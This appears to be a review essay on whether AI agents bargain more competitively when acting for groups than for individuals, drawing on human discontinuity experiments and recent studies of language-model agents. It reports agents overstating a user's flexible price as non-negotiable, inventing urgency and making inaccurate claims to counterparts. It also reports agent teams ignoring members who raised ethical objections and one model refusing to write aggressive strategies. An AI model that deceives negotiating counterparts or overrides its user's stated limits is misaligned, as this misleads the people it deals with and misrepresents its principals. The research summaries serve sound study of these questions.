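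Letting opponents talk does not bring back the gap between groups and individuals, at least at the start of a ten-round game. In Kagel (2018), *Cooperation through communication*, opponents could exchange unrestricted messages, and first-round cooperation rose to between 95 and 100 per cent for both two-person teams and individuals. In the 2003 review, by contrast, free communication was associated with a larger gap.

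The two findings are easier to reconcile if promises work differently in the two settings. A group that breaks its promise in a single round keeps the 175 points, but if it does so in the first of ten rounds, both groups may compete in the other nine. Yet Kagel's players rarely mentioned punishment and wrote mostly about how much more both sides could earn by cooperating. When one side competed early on, the two usually resumed cooperation only after that side had compensated the other, for example by letting it take the higher payoff for a round.

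Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because many of the older experiments also ran for ten trials and allowed talk, and their groups still competed about half the time. Those rates are averages over all trials, whereas Kagel's is for the first round only, when any promise is recent and a betrayal can do harm in the most later rounds. His players also wrote to each other directly, while many of the older groups sent a messenger.

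Team size is another possible reason, though a poor explanation by itself. Kagel and his colleagues used pairs, while the psychologists usually used groups of three or more. One reluctant member can block a change in a pair but may be outnumbered in a group of three. Members of a pair also have less anonymity and only one partner to encourage a selfish choice. However, Müller and Tan's groups and Kamei and Tabero's teams had three members each and still became more cooperative than individuals. An experiment to settle the matter would have to run pairs and larger groups through the same series of supergames.

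The number of opponents may matter more than either talk or team size. Cooper and Kagel's teams learned largely by starting again with new opponents. A team that had wasted one supergame in mutual competition could try something different with an opponent who knew nothing about its past. Many real groups cannot do this. A union and an employer may bargain for decades, but only with each other, which is like playing one very long supergame. The teams' first supergame, when they were most afraid, is therefore the better guide to such groups. If two of them begin badly, the steadiness that helped experienced teams keep cooperating could keep them competing.

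## AI agents that act for firms, households and collectives

An AI agent that bargains for a firm or a household is much like a person who decides alone for a group. The evidence on how competitively human representatives behave is mixed, and an AI agent differs from them in ways that could matter. For example, it takes no share of the earnings and has no teammates to face afterwards.

The question is whether an AI agent competes more when its instructions say it acts for a group than when they say it acts for one user. To test this, an experimenter would have to change only the principal, meaning the person or body the agent acts for, and keep the model, game, payoffs, opponent and other instructions the same. No published experiment seems to have done this. Several come close, but each also changes something else.

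### The closest experiments

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of a small language model play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both competed. If only one competed, that player earned 5 and the other earned 0. They labelled the choices "action a" and "action b" in the prompt so that the usual names could not influence the model.

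In one version, every player met every other player and was told to get the highest personal score. In another, the players formed two teams of three, met only members of the other team, and were told to get the highest total score for their team. The table shows how often each of three models cooperated, in per cent.

| | Playing for its own score | Playing for its team's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3, all rounds** | 22 | 23 |
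| **Qwen3, first rounds only** | 27 | 26 |
| **Phi-4, all rounds** | 21 | 13 |
| **Phi-4, first rounds only** | 29 | 29 |
| **Cogito, all rounds** | 50 | 59 |
| **Cogito, first rounds only** | 61 | 71 |

A discontinuity effect would make the numbers on the right clearly lower. Only Phi-4 shows this pattern, and only after the first round. Cogito cooperated more instead, but it also did worst when Tonini and Galke asked the models about the rules and the state of the game, so its extra cooperation may reflect confusion. They ran each version only five times per model, too few to be confident about gaps of this size.

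The wording of the instructions also matters. If "highest group score" means as many points as possible, an agent should play the same way in both versions, because an agent facing the other team can add to its team's total only by adding to its own. Any difference would then come from acting for a group or facing one. But the phrase could also mean finishing first. Among six separate players, two who cooperate both pull ahead of the rest. Between two teams, mutual cooperation gives each side 3 points and leaves the margin unchanged, so an agent playing to win has no reason to cooperate. The team version may therefore have been a zero-sum contest.

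Tonini and Galke mainly studied whether rivalry makes agents cooperate more with their own side, a separate question from the discontinuity effect. In a third version, agents met both teammates and rivals and had instructions to maximise both scores. Cooperation rose to 32 per cent for Qwen3 and 43 per cent for Phi-4, mostly because teammates cooperated with each other. Tonini and Galke attribute this to the pressure of an external enemy, but the payoffs offer a simpler explanation. Two teammates add 6 points to the team's score if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent maximising its team's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if there is no rival.

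In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) at King's College London asked two models to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated 99 per cent of the time when they played each other, almost the same as its cooperative strategies. Its aggressive strategies cooperated 30 per cent of the time.

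No agent in that study represented a group, but one detail suggests that the kind of principal might affect how competitively an agent acts. An early version of one scenario involved academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when the experimenters moved a similar dilemma to commercial engineering. If models treat hard bargaining as more acceptable for a business than for other principals, a firm's agent could be more competitive than a household's even with the same instructions. This is only an anecdote about one model from 2024.

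*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied games with up to 256 players, each representing an assistant that serves one user. Three models wrote strategies under either selfish or collective instructions. In a public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time under collective instructions and 8 per cent under selfish ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 39 and 14 per cent.

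The groups in this study consisted of all the players in a game, and a collective strategy was meant to help everyone, including opponents. A firm instead wants an agent that looks after the firm's owners while bargaining with everyone else, so the study does not test the discontinuity effect. It also shows that a single word in the instructions can change cooperation by 60 percentage points. A proper test would therefore have to describe the group without also telling the agent to be more selfish.

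### Loyalty written into the instructions

An AI agent's role may require the loyalty that people feel they owe their group. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) holds that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first and should cooperate with other agents only when both sides benefit.

Taken literally, this principle rules out a discontinuity effect. In a single round with Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, a player competes if they value a point for the other side at less than 0.7 of a point for their own. A perfectly loyal agent gives the other side's points no value, so it competes whether it serves one person or a group. The effect can appear only if the agent values outsiders' points above this threshold when it serves one user, say at 0.8, and below it when it serves a group, say at 0.6. The effect is therefore more likely in agents whose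 training also makes them considerate towards outsiders.

Some evidence suggests that group labels can reduce that consideration. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from strongly favouring one recipient to strongly favouring the other. When one recipient came from each group, the agents tended to favour their own group under all three sets of payoffs tested, although nothing in the task required loyalty.

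The favouritism disappeared when the experimenters told the agents that the other group was human. An agent for a firm might therefore treat another firm's agent worse than it would treat a person. The experiment did not test this, because its agents divided points between others and did not play against an opponent.

### Answering to the user

People who lead a group compete more when they have to answer to it. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI agents. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In some negotiations, the agent had its user's preferences in its instructions and bargained alone. In others, it could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

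Agents with a user present earned 13.7 per cent more on average than agents bargaining alone. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17 per cent of negotiations, compared with 3 per cent when they bargained alone. In one case, the user described a price as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable.

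This is good evidence that involving the user can make an agent bargain harder, but the cause is less clear. When the user only replied with remarks like "I'll leave it to you", the agents earned no more than they did alone. When the user spoke freely at the start and then replied passively, the agents earned 7 per cent more. So the extra money came mainly from what the user said.

The user's presence had a clearer effect on honesty. Agents made inaccurate claims to the other side, invented urgency or offered terms outside the deal in 2.6 per cent of negotiations when they were alone, 3.7 per cent with a passive user and 5.5 per cent with an active one. Such behaviour did not earn them more. Some of the errors may have occurred because agents with a user present had to ask about preferences that the other agents could read in their instructions.

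Each user in this experiment represented only himself, so the claim that a user who answers to others would push an agent to bargain harder is an inference, though a reasonable one. A purchasing manager who has to defend a contract to the board may tell the agent to hold out for a better price. The manager's accountability could then make the agent more competitive, even if the model itself responds to groups no differently than to individuals.

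Users can also make agents more competitive by replacing those that earn less. In 2026, Willis and his colleagues simulated 512 users who compared earnings and tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone who had earned more. In public goods games with four players, 40 per cent of users ended up with collective instructions, and the players achieved 65 per cent of the possible gain in total earnings. With 64 players, these figures were 11 per cent and 4 per cent.

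The payoffs explain much of this difference. Each contribution doubles in value and is shared equally among all the players, so a contributor gets back half of what he put in when there are four players and about 3 per cent when there are 64. A firm that keeps only its highest-earning agents could create the same pressure not to contribute, whether or not a model is more competitive when it acts for a group.

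### Several agents deciding together

A firm may use a team of agents instead of one, and the team can discuss its decisions, which a lone representative cannot do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested. In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a proposal for a client, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits. In the other two, they designed software to recommend news and to decide which hospital patients to treat.

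Teams that used Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goal better than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. People who rated the client proposals without knowing who had written them gave the teams 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused the task more often, which explains part of the gap, but most of it remained when the researchers compared only proposals that did what the client asked.

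The researchers' explanation differs from those given for human groups. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider the wider consequences. When an agent raised an ethical objection, the others sometimes ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In human groups, one member who wants to compete can often persuade two who don't, whereas these teams could exclude the objectors without persuading them.

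With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared in the client proposals and the hospital task but did not shrink in the news task. The researchers found no consistent difference in the two OpenAI models they tested. The single agents and the teams worked for the same clients and had no opponent, so the experiment is evidence about who makes a decision, not about whom the decision is for.

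*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes agents more willing to harm one person for the benefit of many. Six models were given moral dilemmas, either alone or in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas that involved directly harming someone, the odds of rating the harm as more acceptable were about 1.8 times as great for groups as for single models.

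This result does not show that agents would use the benefit to many people to justify hard bargaining against outsiders, although that is an obvious justification when acting for a group. In the study, some models became more impartial in groups, while others became less sensitive to moral rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, an impartial agent would cooperate because it counts the other side's larger loss as well as its own side's gain, but an agent that cares less about rules may break a promise to cooperate. No one has yet tested whether a single agent would accept more harm to an opponent because its principal has many members.

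### Whether people would distrust a group's agent

People might treat an agent differently if they knew it represented a group, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played games including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. They were less trusting, cooperative and fair when they knew their opponent was a language model than when it was a person.

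People's beliefs about how a machine works also seem to affect how much they cooperate with it. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment in *When Trust Collides* (2025), people cooperated less in the early rounds with an opponent described as a rule-based AI than with one described as a language model. One participant wanted to make a good impression on the language model so that it would learn to cooperate. People may see less point in doing this if they think an agent is following fixed instructions from a company.

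In *Is Human-Robot Interaction More Competitive Between Groups Than Between Individuals?*, Fraune, Sherrin and colleagues (2019) examined competition when one or three people faced one or three robots. But the number of machines can differ from the number of people they represent, since a single opponent could be an agent for a thousand shareholders.

Experiments with people give some reason to expect distrust of an agent that acts for a firm. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* found that groups facing individuals and individuals facing groups did not differ significantly in how much they competed, and that competition was highest when both sides were groups. If people see a firm's agent as the firm itself, they may respond to it as they would to a group. However, they may already assume that every AI agent works for some company, in which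 case naming the company would change little.

An AI agent might also distrust another group's agent because it has learned from human writing that groups are competitive. This is speculation, and asking the agent what it expects would not be enough to test it, because the agent may not act on its expectations. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which models held a correct belief or plan and then acted against it.

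### One roof repair for three kinds of principal

The principal also affects what counts as doing the job well. Suppose an AI agent is arranging a roof repair. A contractor whose costs are £9,000 offers to do it for £10,000, and the next cheapest quote is £11,000. The agent can accept the offer or claim that £9,400 is the most its side will pay. If the contractor gives in, the buyer saves £600. If he walks away, the buyer pays £1,000 more and the contractor loses his £1,000 profit.

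Let *q* be the chance that the contractor gives in. The claim saves money on average if 600*q* is greater than 1,000(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above 62.5 per cent. If the agent estimates *q* at 70 per cent, the average cost is £9,880, or £120 less than the offer.

If the agent acts for a firm whose managers want to save its owners as much money as possible, it should make the claim, unless the managers forbid bluffing. But suppose the firm needs five more repairs, and the contractor will discover the bluff and charge £100 extra for each. A successful bluff would then save only £100, so *q* would have to be above 91 per cent for the claim to be worth making. A duty to the owners is therefore a reason to compete in some deals and cooperate in others.

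Firms also repeat their mistakes more often. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could not afford to deal with individually, which multiplies both gains and errors. If the true chance were 50 per cent, each bluff would cost £200 on average, or £200,000 over a thousand such repairs.

In a household, the agent may first have to find out what its principal wants. One partner cares only about the price. The other is worried about the leak and would rather lose £2,500 than have the deal collapse, so she wants the agent to bluff only if *q* is above about 81 per cent. If *q* is 70 per cent, the partners disagree. If the agent gives their wishes equal weight, the threshold is about 74 per cent, so it should accept the offer.

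The result may depend on which partner instructs the agent. Pan and colleagues' agents responded strongly to what a user told them, so an agent might bluff for the first partner and accept for the second, though their experiment didn't test users with conflicting wishes. A household's agent can also say truthfully that someone else has to agree, which could help it get a lower price without bluffing.

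Now suppose the roof belongs to twenty flats, whose owners vote 11 to 9 to pay no more than £9,400. The limit is now real, so the agent can state it honestly. But the agent must refuse £10,000 even if it learns during the talks that the contractor will probably walk away. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that he gives in, refusing costs the owners £360 more on average than accepting. They could avoid this by voting for a higher limit and letting the agent use its judgement below it.

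Each owner has little at stake, since each flat's share of the bill is £500 under the offer, £470 if the contractor gives in and £550 if he doesn't. The contractor bears his whole loss alone. If he gave in, an agent that counted people might see twenty winners and one loser, although the owners together would gain exactly the £600 that he lost.

The collective is also the principal most like the groups in the human experiments. Wildschut and Insko's students competed more when they merely believed that a majority vote would decide for their group. If the owners of the flats behave the same way when they vote, they will give the agent more competitive instructions than an owner would give for himself. The discontinuity effect could then appear in the agent's bargaining even if the model treated every principal alike. This seems the most likely way for the human finding to carry over to AI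 agents, but nobody has tested it.

### Reasons to expect no effect

An AI agent may compete harder for a group than for an individual, even though it has no share in the pay. Song's human representatives kept more for their groups than they did for themselves, although each had less to gain personally. Concern for other people's earnings may therefore be enough to make a representative competitive, and instructions can give an agent something that works like that concern. This evidence weakens the argument that an agent should behave the same way for a group as for an individual because it can't be greedy for itself and doesn't need teammates to reassure it that a selfish choice is acceptable. That argument assumes that personal greed and reassurance are the main reasons groups compete.

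Training could also make agents fair to everyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* says that models tend to be more cooperative than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists a 2023 result in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. If a model is cooperative by default and its instructions don't override this, it may cooperate as much when acting for a group as when acting for an individual.

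That default may not last. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 was more forgiving than human players, while GPT-4 was more inclined to retaliate. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also mentions an ultimatum experiment in which agents with better reasoning came closer to the self-interested solution of game theory. Even an equal split may not reflect a concern for fairness, because a model may choose it as the obvious answer. Firms also have a reason to use training or instructions to remove any generosity that costs them money.

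Repeated dealings may give agents a better reason to cooperate. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points a round against each other, while its aggressive ones earned 2.09 against cooperative opponents. Against aggressive opponents, the aggressive strategies earned slightly more than the cooperative ones, 1.81 points compared with 1.55. A principal who cared only about points should therefore have chosen a cooperative strategy if the chance of facing a cooperative opponent was above about 22 per cent. This applies to firms and single users alike, so well-informed principals of both kinds might give their agents similar instructions.

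*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents that learned to cooperate over ten rounds of bidding by keeping their bids low, though the prompt had told them to signal that they wanted to cooperate, match low bids and punish exploitation. The result shows that agents can carry out such a plan, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would choose one themselves. If someone is selling what the agents are bidding for, their cooperation comes at the seller's expense.

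Repeated dealings can make agents less competitive only if the agents remember whom they have dealt with. A firm may keep records of every supplier, while a household may hire a roofer once in twenty years. Firms' agents could therefore be less competitive than those of individual users, the opposite of what one would expect from the human experiments.

Agents can also make agreements that are harder to break than the spoken promises in the human experiments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* develops such contracts and tests them in bargaining over several resources. Without the contracts, agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. A binding contract removes the chance to exploit a cooperative opponent and much of the reason to fear being exploited, so it should reduce competition whether the agents act for groups or individuals. But the two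 sides still have to agree on the terms, and an agent whose instructions come from a vote may have less freedom to do so.
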